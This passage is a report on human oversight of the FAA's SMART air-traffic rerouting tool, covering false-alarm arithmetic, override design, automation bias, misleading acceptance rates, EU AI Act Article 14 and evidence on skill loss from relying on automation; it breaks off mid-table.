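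The staff also need to recognize a bad plan. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that unskilled people can't supervise automation because they wouldn't know what to look for. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) revisits her argument and applies it to taking over from automation as well.

### How many alarms are real

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if bad plans are rare. For example, if 1 percent of a planner's recommendations are bad, and a monitor catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, about 85 percent of its alarms will be false.

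Out of 2,000 recommendations, 20 are bad and the monitor catches 18. It also flags 99 of the 1,980 good ones. That makes 117 alarms, of which only 18, or about 15 percent, are real. In general, if p is the share of bad plans, c the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of good plans that it wrongly flags, then:

share of alarms that are real = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

The table shows what happens to 2,000 recommendations when one of these numbers changes or the operation adds a second monitor.

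| Situation | Bad plans caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor described above | 18 of 20 | 99 | 15% |
| It catches every bad plan | 20 of 20 | 99 | 17% |
| It wrongly flags 1% of good plans instead of 5% | 18 of 20 | 20 | 48% |
| Two such monitors must both object | 16 of 20 | 5 | 77% |
| On a stormy day, 10% of plans are bad | 180 of 200 | 90 | 67% |

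Catching the last two bad plans hardly raises the share of alarms that are real, because almost all false alarms come from good plans. Requiring two monitors to agree raises it much more, but lets two more bad plans through. The 77 percent figure holds only if the monitors make mistakes independently. If they use the same weather feed, they will often be wrong together, and the real figure will be lower.

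Managers who have spent a calm month finding that five out of six alarms are false may dismiss the next one without looking, even on a stormy day, when two out of three are real. The display could help by showing how often alarms have been real in similar weather.

At SMART's early pace of 180 reroutes in 50 days, a monitor like this would raise an alarm about once every five days, and managers could easily check each one. If the planner made 2,000 recommendations a day, managers would face nearly five alarms an hour around the clock.

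The same low pace makes it hard to measure how well the monitor works. To test it on 100 bad plans, the FAA would need about 10,000 recommendations, which would take more than seven years at 180 every 50 days. The FAA would do better to use a copy of the planner that can't affect real flights, replaying past storms and introducing faults such as a frozen roster. These tests can measure how many faults the monitor catches, but only normal operation will show how often it flags a good plan.

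### The time budget

Noticing a failure is useful only if people still have time to respond. The time margin, which the previous section calculates from the stored plans, has to cover three steps:

time to notice + time to decide + time to switch < time margin

The time available to recover starts running out when the planner fails, even if nobody has noticed. FirstEnergy had 112 minutes between losing its alarms and the start of the cascade. It took 88 of them to notice the loss, which left 24 for everything else. Grid operators could relieve an overloaded line by canceling power sales between utilities, but that usually took 30 to 60 minutes to work, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. When FirstEnergy noticed at 3:42 p.m., only faster and more drastic measures, such as cutting off customers, were left.

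When a plan is bad, the margin also depends on when people act on the plan. In a hypothetical case, SMART's weather feed freezes at 11 a.m. on the day of the Reagan National storms. The spare controllers go home at 2 p.m., the six flights leave their gates at about 3 p.m., and at 4:15 p.m. they reach the point where the paths split. Managers need 20 minutes to decide what to do and 40 minutes to switch to the fallback.

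| How they find out | Noticed | Fallback working | What they can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data-age alarm with a 20-minute limit | 11:20 a.m. | 12:20 p.m. | Staffing, departure times, fuel and route |
| A simpler model with its own weather feed disagrees | 12:30 p.m. | 1:30 p.m. | The same, with half an hour left to keep the spare controllers |
| The storm isn't where SMART predicted | 2:10 p.m. | 3:10 p.m. | The route only |
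| A controller reports storms on the western path | 4 p.m. | 5 p.m. | Neither route nor staffing, so controllers must turn or hold the flights |

Managers can gain time by taking a cheap precaution before they are sure the plan has failed. Most alarms will be false, so switching to the fallback for each one would waste capacity. Instead, the duty manager could ask the supervisor to keep the spare controllers for another half hour while someone checks the weather feed. A false alarm would then cost the FAA only some overtime pay.

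An operation can use a drill to measure how long its staff take to notice that the planner has failed. The instructor freezes one of the planner's feeds without warning during a simulated busy day and records the time until the staff notice. If that takes two of the three hours available, they have one hour left to decide and switch to the fallback.

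## Designing the override

A manager who suspects at 11 a.m. that a plan is wrong still needs a way to act on that suspicion. She might reject SMART's western route, change it, withdraw it after her facility has accepted it, or stop SMART from advising on that airspace for the rest of the day. These overrides need separate rules because they involve different people and undo different things.

### Four kinds of override

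The simplest override is to reject a recommendation before it takes effect. Each reviewer, including the airline, should be able to do this alone. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026), the FAA passes reroutes to the airlines once a facility has accepted them, and the airlines can also accept or decline them.

If the manager rejects the western route, someone may have to find another plan for the storm. The rejection also needs to reach the planner, because its order of arrivals may depend on the six flights going west. SMART updates its recommendations continuously, according to the FAA. If every update brings back the western route with a slightly different departure time, the manager will have to reject it repeatedly, and she may eventually give in. A rejected recommendation should stay rejected until something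 relevant changes, such as the storm's position. If nobody responds to a recommendation, it should expire.

A manager can also *edit* a recommendation, for example by sending four flights west and holding the other two at their gates. The planner never calculated this new plan, and the two held flights might arrive during a rush. The software should show her the likely effect of the edit without preventing it. The log should keep both versions, or a plan she largely rewrote will later count as one she accepted.

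A plan is harder to withdraw once it has been accepted, because airlines and supervisors have begun to rely on it. The software could list which flights are still at their gates, which are in the air, and who has changed their own plans in response. This would be more useful than an "undo" button, which would be misleading because it can't bring back an aircraft that has taken off.

Finally, a manager can *suspend* the planner for an area or a period. Suppose two controllers in the western sector call in sick and the roster feed doesn't show it. The local manager could block every recommendation that adds traffic to that sector until 8 p.m., while SMART keeps working elsewhere. She shouldn't have to prove SMART wrong first. The planner must then stop treating the sector as available when it plans for the neighboring ones.

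A suspension doesn't cancel plans that people have already accepted, so the software should display those plans and prompt the user to decide what to do with them. The MISO analyst forgot the trigger he had switched off before the 2003 blackout, so the software should also show the suspension on every screen, with a time for review.

The table shows how an air traffic service might set the rules for the Reagan National example. The times are illustrative.

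| Override | Who may do it | How fast it must work | What it undoes | What the log keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | Any reviewer, or the airline for its own flights | At once | Nothing yet, but the planner must recalculate anything that assumed acceptance | Who rejected it, when, the data on screen and a short reason |
| Edit | The local manager within her own airspace. The Command Center must agree if traffic moves elsewhere | The predicted effect appears within a minute | The parts of the plan that she changed | Both versions, and the forecast for each |
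| Withdraw | The manager who accepted it, or the Command Center. Supervisors and controllers can request it | Everyone affected knows within five minutes, ideally before the flights leave their gates at 3 p.m. | Routes, departure times, fuel and staffing, as far as each is still reversible | Who received the notice, and what had become irreversible by then |
| Suspend | The local manager for her own airspace, or the duty manager at the Command Center for the whole country | Within seconds | Recommendations that nobody has accepted | The area, start time, reason, review time and who ended it |

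### Overriding a plan that a facility has accepted

In an October 2026 letter published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, members of Congress asked the FAA whether controllers and traffic management specialists can override a SMART recommendation even "after local facility leadership has accepted" it. They also asked how much weight the staff should give SMART's advice, how the agency documents an override, and whether it records acceptances and overrides in the National Traffic Management Log, where traffic managers enter the restrictions they impose. The members wanted answers by October 19.

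The FAA doesn't appear to have answered these questions in public. On November 24, a group of House Democrats wrote that they had "yet to receive any substantive information" proving that the agency had validated SMART before expanding it. The FAA said it would respond to them directly, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. In the same letter, the lawmakers asked how the agency measures the use of SMART's recommendations, MeriTalk reports.

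According to ExecutiveGov, the FAA has confirmed only that local leaders can reject a recommendation. A controller can still turn one of the six flights away from another aircraft, but that is tactical control and doesn't change the plan, so the other five flights will arrive in the sector.

The gap matters most after the plan is accepted and before the flights enter the sector. If a controller coming on duty at 2 p.m. sees that the western sector is short-staffed, she needs to know whom to call and whether that person can withdraw the plan. Without a procedure, she might assume that management has already considered the problem.

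### Why people accept bad advice

A recommendation can strongly influence a decision even when a person has the formal authority to make it. Phillip Buckendorf, whose company built SMART, told KUNR that "the machine never makes a decision", which fairly describes who has that authority but not how much the recommendation can influence them.

Layton, Smith and McCoy compared three versions of a flight-planning tool in their 1994 paper, *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. Thirty airline pilots each used one version to replan simulated flights around bad weather. With the simplest version, pilots sketched a route and the computer worked out its consequences. Another version also let them ask for a route that met conditions they chose, such as a limit on turbulence. The most automated version proposed its own route as soon as it found a problem with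 the current one.

In some cases the computer proposed a poor route because its model of the situation was incomplete. Pilots who saw such a proposal at the start were more likely to choose a poor route than pilots who had to start planning on their own. The timing of the advice matters because a person who sees a finished route first tends to judge whether it is acceptable and may never look for a better one. SMART also gives its recommendations to a local manager as finished routes.

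The pilots who accepted a poor route made an error of *commission*, which means they followed wrong advice. Automation bias can also cause errors of *omission*, in which people miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found both kinds of error in a simulated flight task in 1999. Volunteers with a highly but not perfectly reliable aid missed events it didn't flag, and followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. People without the aid did better at monitoring.

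An override does nothing about errors of omission, because there is no recommendation to reject. If SMART fails to predict that a sector in Ohio will be full at five o'clock, the manager there sees an empty list. She will find the problem only if she looks at the traffic herself.

The October letter cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey as evidence that people rely too much on automated advice. The review found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. It also concluded that training and instructions can't prevent this bias, so telling traffic managers to "stay alert" is unlikely to be enough.

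*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a more recent experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. The doctors received six written cases and advice from a chatbot. For half of them, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85 percent for the others. Doctors reading written cases work in very different conditions from traffic managers with live radar, but the result suggests that the problem is not limited to older software or untrained users.

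The finding about teams is a problem for SMART, because the FAA relies on several people reviewing each recommendation. Suppose 50 recommendations are bad, and four reviewers in a row each catch half of the bad ones that reach them. About three get through. But if the first reviewer catches half and the other three, assuming she has already checked, each catch only one in ten, about 18 get through. A long chain of approvals catches far fewer bad plans if reviewers treat an earlier approval as evidence that the plan is good.

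### Why people refuse good advice

People can also be too reluctant to follow a machine. Hilburn, Westin and Borst studied this in *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?* (2014) and reported further on the work in *Strategic Conformance* (2016). They first recorded how 16 professional controllers resolved conflicts between aircraft in a simulator. Later the controllers faced the same conflicts with advice that appeared to come from automation. Some of this advice was the controller's own earlier solution, and some was a different controller's.

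The controllers accepted their own solutions more often than the others and responded to them faster. But they rejected some of their own solutions, which they had considered good enough when they came up with them.

A controller's rejection of a computer's advice doesn't prove that the advice was bad. The controller may distrust the machine, or may just be inconsistent. Someone who turns an aircraft left on Monday might turn it right on Thursday, with no computer involved. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show controllers the same solutions labeled as their own.

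Layton and colleagues studied flight replanning, which resembles a traffic manager's work, while the controllers in the other experiment were resolving conflicts in real time. Even so, the two experiments together rule out simply urging air traffic staff to be more skeptical as a remedy, because staff may then reject more good plans as well as more bad ones. An air traffic service should aim to help its staff tell good plans from bad.

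### What airline dispatchers did with Flyways

Airline dispatchers' use of Flyways, the earlier tool from SMART's vendor, shows how professionals treated this kind of advice in daily work. Dispatchers choose each flight's route before departure and share legal responsibility for its safety with the pilots. Alaska Airlines (2021) reported that in a six-month trial, Flyways found a possible improvement for 64 percent of the airline's mainline flights, and dispatchers accepted 32 percent of its recommendations. If Flyways made one recommendation for each of those flights, dispatchers used its route on about one mainline flight in five.

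In *Alaska Airlines pioneers A.I. to plan flight routes, saving fuel and time* (Kahn, 2021), Pasha Saleh, then the airline's director of flight operations, gave two reasons why dispatchers rejected routes from Flyways. Flyways sometimes suggested a route toward a storm that it predicted would clear before the aircraft arrived, and a dispatcher might not want to take that risk. Dispatchers also knew that the FAA prefers certain routes and might reject an alternative, even an efficient one.

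The second reason is unrelated to whether Flyways had found a good route. It also matters less with SMART, because the FAA itself is proposing the change. A dispatcher who receives a SMART reroute knows that the Command Center and the local facility have already agreed to it, so the reroute is easier to accept without much thought. Jim Starnes, a Delta dispatcher who speaks for a dispatchers' union, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that SMART's effect "remains to be seen".

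Saleh gave a higher acceptance rate, about half, in Travel Weekly's *Alaska Airlines shortens flight times and saves money with AI tool*. Dispatchers may have accepted more suggestions after the trial, or he may have been speaking imprecisely. The 32 percent figure is better for the trial because the airline published it as a trial result.

Alaska expected acceptance to rise as dispatchers got used to the software. By 2026, a manager there had told OPB that dispatchers were skeptical at first but came round fairly quickly once they saw results. They could be responding sensibly to good advice, or they could be checking it less. To tell which, Alaska would need to know how many of the accepted routes were poor and how many of the rejected ones would have worked. It can't work out either number from the 480,000 gallons of fuel it saved in the trial.

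### Four ways to help people judge the advice

#### Asking for the person's own plan first

Travel Weekly reports that when Alaska Airlines dispatchers began using Flyways, they still did their own analysis and chose a preferred route. The software alerted them if it calculated that another route would be more efficient. This order should reduce the problem that Layton and colleagues found, because dispatchers look for a route themselves before seeing the computer's.

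Experiments give this approach qualified support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people online to replace ingredients in meals to reduce carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. They tested several ways to make people think before relying on the advice, including having them decide first. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding an explanation did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most.

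Fogliato and colleagues found a more serious drawback in *Who Goes First?* (2022), in which 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded their own findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer seems to have made them defend it. Recording their findings first didn't make them slower overall, though.

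With fewer than four reroutes a day, the FAA could ask the manager for her own plan every time, before she sees SMART's. If SMART made thousands of recommendations a day, the FAA would have to ask only about the ones hardest to reverse, such as a reroute that also leads a supervisor to send controllers home. Her plan could be rough, such as "hold two, send four west", so that she has less to defend when she sees SMART's version. If the two plans differ a lot, a colleague should review both without knowing which is SMART's.

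#### Showing alternatives and assumptions

A planning system can offer several routes and list the assumptions behind each. For the western route, it might show that the plan relies on the storm moving east at 25 miles an hour and on a staffing roster from 6 a.m. A manager who knows that two controllers have since gone home can then see that the roster is out of date.

Explanations don't always help, though. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct, so a fluent explanation can make a bad route more convincing.

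*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) is more encouraging. In its five experiments, people solved mazes with an AI's help, and explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer easier to check. Differences in how much explanations help people check answers probably account for much of the disagreement between studies. A manager can check an explanation like "this route works only if the storm stays east of Richmond until 5:30," but not one like "the western route minimizes total delay."

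The alternatives also have to differ in ways that matter. Three western routes that depend on the same storm forecast will all fail if that forecast is wrong. A better list would include a western route, an eastern one and the option of holding the flights on the ground. Each extra option takes time to read, so a long list could slow managers on the days when they have the least time.

#### Slowing down the acceptance of high-stakes changes

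A planner could require a short wait or a second approval before a plan with serious consequences takes effect. Buçinca and colleagues tested a delay, among other methods, but theirs came before people saw the advice and gave them time to think for themselves. If the delay comes after a manager has read the recommendation, she might just do something else until she can accept it.

Waiting five extra minutes on a reroute does little harm at 10 a.m., but at 2:55 p.m., with flights leaving at three, the same delay could determine the outcome by itself. The operation should therefore shorten the wait as the deadline approaches, and never apply it to a rejection or a suspension. Where the stakes justify a second approval, the second person should examine the plan before learning what the first decided, to avoid the weak chain of reviewers described above.

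#### Making rejection as easy as acceptance

If accepting a plan takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation, a busy manager has a reason to accept it regardless of its merits. Flyways prompted dispatchers for an explanation when they rejected a route, so that the software could improve. The explanations are valuable, but collecting them this way creates extra work only for the people who disagree.

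In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review AI suggestions in a labeling task. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. A traffic manager has far more reason to care about the outcome than someone labeling data online, but rejecting a recommendation may require her to produce a whole new traffic plan. If she has no time to do that, she should be able to reject the recommendation and pass the problem to the Command Center.

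An operation can ask for a one-word reason, such as "weather" or "staffing", whether people accept or reject the advice, and collect the details after the busy period. Making rejection easier can lead people to reject more good advice, but this usually causes a delay, while a bad plan that gets through can overload a controller.

Pressure from above can also make rejection difficult. According to CNA, the House Democrats mentioned in their November letter reports that the FAA may have retaliated against staff who questioned whether it was safe to introduce SMART so quickly. The reports are unproven, but if managers believe them, making the system's advice easy to reject won't help much.

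### Why acceptance rates mislead

A high acceptance rate is not reliable evidence that a planner's advice works, nor is a high rejection rate reliable evidence that people are checking it, although organizations often cite the rates this way.

Suppose a planner makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are bad, and the staff reject 50. If they choose at random, they will catch two or three bad ones on average, because 5 percent of the recommendations are bad. If they use good judgment, they might catch 40. The acceptance rate is 95 percent in both cases. The table adds a more cautious group that rejects 200.

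| How the staff reject | Bad plans caught | Good plans lost | Bad plans accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at random | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | 47 or 48 | 95% |
| 50 with good judgment | 40 | 10 | 10 | 95% |
| 200 with more caution | 45 | 155 | 5 | 80% |

The cautious group catches five more bad plans than the group with good judgment, but loses 145 more good ones. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm a bad plan does. A manager can't tell this from the acceptance rate, and one who sees only the last column might think the first two groups are equally good.

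The only acceptance figure available for SMART has the same weakness. Delta told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that FAA facilities in the Atlanta area had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, or 86 percent. According to Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026), the magazine Airways pointed out that the FAA's announcement of the nationwide expansion didn't include an acceptance rate.

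If three of those 58 recommendations were bad, the eight rejections might have included all three, but people rejecting eight at random would miss all three almost two-thirds of the time. Comparing the 86 percent with the 32 percent for Flyways also doesn't establish that SMART gives better advice, because specialists in Washington and the Command Center had already reviewed the recommendations that reached Atlanta, while Flyways sent its suggestions straight to dispatchers.

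An operation should instead measure the share of bad plans that people catch and the share of good plans that they accept. It is hard to know which plans were bad. In a simulator, instructors can plant bad plans, such as a route through a sector with no spare controllers, and count how many the staff reject. For real recommendations, experienced managers can later review a random sample of accepted and rejected plans, using only the information available at the time and without knowing what the original manager decided. They can also compare a rejected route with the storm's path, although a route that would have stayed clear of the storm may still have been too risky to accept at the time.

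The log needs to record the forecast the manager saw as well as their yes or no. Without the forecast, a reviewer can't tell a reasonable decision from a careless one.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and notice when it isn't working as it should. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar control that brings it to a safe state.

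The article names automation bias and requires that the people in charge can remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system, especially when it makes recommendations. This may be the weakest part of the article, given the evidence that awareness alone does little. The duty to make output reversible is more demanding for a planning system, because an operation can't reverse a reroute once the flights have passed the point where the routes split. The planning system's designers would have to show people how long each plan remains reversible.

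The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water, and in the management of road traffic. A planning system that helps a grid operator decide which power plants to run could qualify, but only if it is a safety component. One that only looks for the cheapest fuel probably wouldn't. Article 14 also covers AI safety components in certain regulated products, such as machinery and lifts.

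These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. An EU amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Air traffic management isn't on the list. Instead, the Act requires the EU to take Article 14 and the other high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components, which is partly why EASA has made its current proposals. A European service would have to follow any override rules that result. For SMART, the FAA still has to decide who can withdraw an accepted plan.

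## Keeping people able to plan without the system

A manager who withdraws a bad plan still has to come up with a better one. She may be out of practice if she has relied on SMART for years, and a colleague who joined last year may never have planned without it.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how automation can weaken the people who are supposed to take over from it. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument has five steps:

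1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, who mostly watch the system and step in when it can't cope.
2. Stepping in takes skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator who has only watched for years may have become an inexperienced one.
3. Knowledge fades too. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They remember little of what they learn only in a classroom.
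4. Someone who hasn't been running the process lacks a current picture of it. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to build one up.
5. People usually have to take over because something has gone wrong. They therefore face a harder problem than usual, with less practice than they used to have.

A traffic manager used to learn by planning routes on routine afternoons, with one line of storms and a full staff. SMART now proposes those routes, so she plans them herself only on difficult days, such as when two lines of storms meet and the weather feed fails.

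The fourth step applies less to planning than to running a chemical plant, because a manager who loses SMART at noon may have an hour or two to study the traffic. The other steps apply fully. Bainbridge also pointed out that the supervisor operators call for help will be out of practice as well, so the duty manager at the Command Center needs to practice too.

Bainbridge's paper makes an argument but contains no new measurements. Later researchers have tried to find out how much skill people lose, how fast, and which skills they lose first.

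### Flight planning over nine weeks

The experiment closest to a traffic manager's work is in Katherine Volz's 2018 master's thesis at Iowa State University, *Cognitive skill degradation*. She and her supervisor, Michael Dorneich, later published the work as *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning*.

Volz first interviewed pilots about how they plan flights. They said they let software do the exact calculations and made rough estimates themselves to check the answers. She concluded that calculation and estimation were the skills most likely to fade. Pilots who lose these skills can't notice when the software is wrong.

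She then taught 59 students to work out headings, fuel and flight times with an E6-B, a hand-held device that works like a slide rule. None had planned a flight before, and each had to pass a practice test without errors. They returned for five sessions, two weeks apart, and 46 completed all five. One group always used the E6-B, another alternated between it and a tablet that did the calculations, and a third used the tablet in all but the first and last sessions. The table compares the first and last sessions, in which everyone used the E6-B.

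| Group | Correct answers | Workload score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand every time | 73% to 50% | 3.2 to 2.6 | 8.2 to 6.8 |
| Alternating | 75% to 47% | 3.9 to 3.9 | 8.3 to 8.9 |
| Tablet in the middle three sessions | 78% to 37% | 4.2 to 5.7 | 8.6 to 10.1 |

Students who had relied on the tablet lost about twice as much accuracy as those who had always worked by hand. In the last session, they also found the work harder and took about 50% longer, but the difference in accuracy between the groups in that session could have been due to chance.

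The group that always worked by hand got worse too, almost entirely between the first and second sessions. Volz suggests this was because nobody told the students which answers were wrong. Much of the decline in every group may therefore be students forgetting, as people ordinarily do, what they had learned in a single sitting. The experiment also had no group that took eight weeks off, so it can't show that using the tablet is worse than doing nothing. It does suggest that working with the tablet is a poor substitute for practice by hand.

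The alternating group worked by hand every four weeks, and its workload didn't rise, which is weak evidence in favor of monthly practice. A manager with 10 years of experience would probably forget more slowly than these students, but rerouting traffic around a storm is much harder than calculating fuel.

### Airline pilots who lost their place

Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

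The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. Without the autopilot, they followed 95 of 96 assigned courses during the arrival, although they had more trouble holding their speed. Only two of the 16 said they ever practiced with all the automatic aids turned off.

The researchers then took away the computer that keeps track of the route. All but one of the pilots could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it, but errors increased as the flight went on. Four didn't set the final approach course, seven misjudged the point where they should have abandoned the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

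These pilots still knew how to operate the equipment, but they had difficulty keeping track of where they were and what had to happen next. A traffic manager might likewise remember how to bring up a sector's traffic count but lose track of which flights she has already moved and which sector will fill up as a result.

Casner and colleagues also gave the pilots a faulty altimeter. All 16 said something was wrong, but five didn't check the other altimeters, and all five left their assigned altitude. Pilots who had practiced puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better. The researchers suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures, which doesn't prepare pilots for an unfamiliar one.

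The experiment had no comparison group, and nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier, so it can't prove that they had once done better. But an older experiment supports that interpretation. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying. The trainees had retained their handling of the controls well, but their memory for procedures and their mental calculations had deteriorated significantly.

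Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was working also made more navigation errors. Following the automation closely may preserve skill, or some pilots may be better at both paying attention and navigating.

### Endoscopists working without AI

The most discussed evidence from daily work with AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but used it only on certain days.

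The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterward. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

The total number of examinations also rose over the same period, from 795 to 1,382, because Poland had suspended a screening program and the clinics used the free time to see other patients. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas even if they have lost no skill. Detection rates also fell the most at the clinics where they had been highest, which can happen by chance after an unusually good period. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

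In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. He thought they might have changed their habits instead. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that detection of advanced growths didn't decline significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

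With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than they had without AI a few months earlier. This also gives some reason for doubt, because something besides lost skill, such as the heavier workload, may have reduced detection both with and without AI. The difference could also be chance.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, reached the opposite conclusion. They followed one center for three years, with AI in half its examination rooms, and compared 4,712 matched patients. Detection without AI didn't decline, and doctors who were already good at it improved. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that developers of the AI system were on the research team and that the study included no beginners.

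In both studies, doctors still did about half of the examinations without AI after it was introduced. They therefore got regular practice working without it, but a manager who uses SMART on every shift would not. Neither study shows what happens to people who use AI all the time.

### Controllers and dispatchers

Recent work on air traffic controllers contains more warnings about skill loss than measurements of it. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) cites several studies that warn that controllers could lose skills if they only supervise an AI agent that handles the traffic. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* reported in January 2026 that no system in operation automated controllers' decisions, so researchers can't yet observe this loss in a working control room.

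Dispatchers would be easier to study. Those at Alaska Airlines have worked with Flyways for years. The airline could have them plan for a simulated stormy day without the tool and compare their plans with those of dispatchers who have never used it. If Alaska's dispatchers did just as well, that would be reassuring about SMART, although they may have stayed in practice by continuing to choose their own routes first.

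### Losing a skill and never learning it

Most of the people in these studies had learned a skill before they began to rely on automation. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the loss of a skill someone already had. In principle, the remedy is simply for people to resume the practice they gave up. The loss is also fairly easy to detect, because their earlier results are available for comparison.

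A new manager who has always worked with SMART has no results from before it and no unaided planning skills to refresh. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. If a tenth of an air traffic service's managers leave and are replaced each year, then seven years after the planner arrives (2033 for SMART), more than half of those on duty will have started since its arrival.

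*The enrichment paradox* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues. Students who practiced with GPT-4 in four 90-minute sessions scored 17 percent lower on an exam they took without it. When the software gave hints but no answers, the drop disappeared. School exams differ greatly from traffic management, but a trainee who always sees SMART's finished route is in much the same position as the students who got answers.

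New managers should therefore learn to plan by hand first, and pass a test on a simulated storm without SMART. After that, SMART could give them hints, such as a warning that the sector to the north is filling up, but keep its route hidden until they have proposed their own. The pilots in Volz's interviews thought it vital to learn flight planning by hand before using software. This makes training longer, which is a problem for an agency short of staff.

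Experienced managers don't need that course. Short, regular sessions on difficult days, focused on forecasting and keeping track of a large plan, should be enough for them. The same sessions would do little for someone who had never learned the basics.

### How rarely staff meet a real failure

Managers can't rely on real failures for practice. Suppose the planner fails twice a year, for one shift each time, and a fifth of the managers are on duty during each failure. Each manager then meets an average of 2 × 1/5 = 0.4 failures a year, or one every two and a half years.

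Some managers will wait much longer. Each has a 4/5 chance of missing any one failure, so the chance of missing all five in two and a half years is (4/5)⁵, or about 33 percent. In a group of 50, about 16 would not have experienced a failure by then. If only one failure in five falls on a stormy day, a manager will experience a failure during a storm about once every twelve and a half years.

A more reliable planner makes these gaps longer, as the table shows.

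| How often the planner fails | Average wait for one manager | Managers who meet no failure in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | 2.5 years | 1% |
| Once a year | 5 years | 11% |
| Once every two years | 10 years | 33% |
| Once every five years | 25 years | 64% |

For this reason, Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

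### Four ways to practice

The most direct remedy is to schedule shifts on which managers plan without the AI. Bainbridge suggested that plant operators briefly take manual control in every shift. One shift a month would give a traffic manager 12 sessions a year, 30 times as many as she would get from real failures in the case shown in the first row of the table. A colleague can watch SMART's recommendations and step in if the manual plan looks unsafe. However, supervisors will be tempted to schedule these shifts on quiet days, when there is little to plan.

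Managers can practice handling storms in a simulator. Bainbridge thought a very simple one was adequate for teaching the basic behavior of a process, so an air traffic service could start by replaying recorded traffic and weather on an ordinary computer. Instructors should change the failure each time. In one drill SMART might stop, in another its roster might be six hours old, and in a third there might be no failure. If every drill contains a frozen weather feed, managers will learn to look for that particular fault. Something similar may have happened to the pilots whose training didn't help them.

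Managers can also make their own plan before looking at SMART's, which the previous section recommends as protection against bad advice. Doing so gives them practice during normal work, with the feedback that Volz's students lacked. But a manager who learns only to match SMART's plan will repeat its mistakes, so she should also compare both plans with what the storm did. If she still uses SMART's traffic forecast, she is practicing how to choose a route but not how to forecast traffic.

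Finally, an operation can require a minimum amount of recent practice, as aviation regulators do for pilots. According to Casner and colleagues, a pilot who has been inactive for more than six months may not fly on instruments. The pilots they tested had flown an average of 623 hours in the past year, but none had been practicing navigation without the computer, so a traffic manager's minimum should count only planning done without SMART. No experiment shows how often she needs this practice, so a monthly minimum is a guess to adjust after the first drills.

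The costs in the table are for an imaginary service with 50 managers.

| Remedy | Cost | How to tell whether it works |
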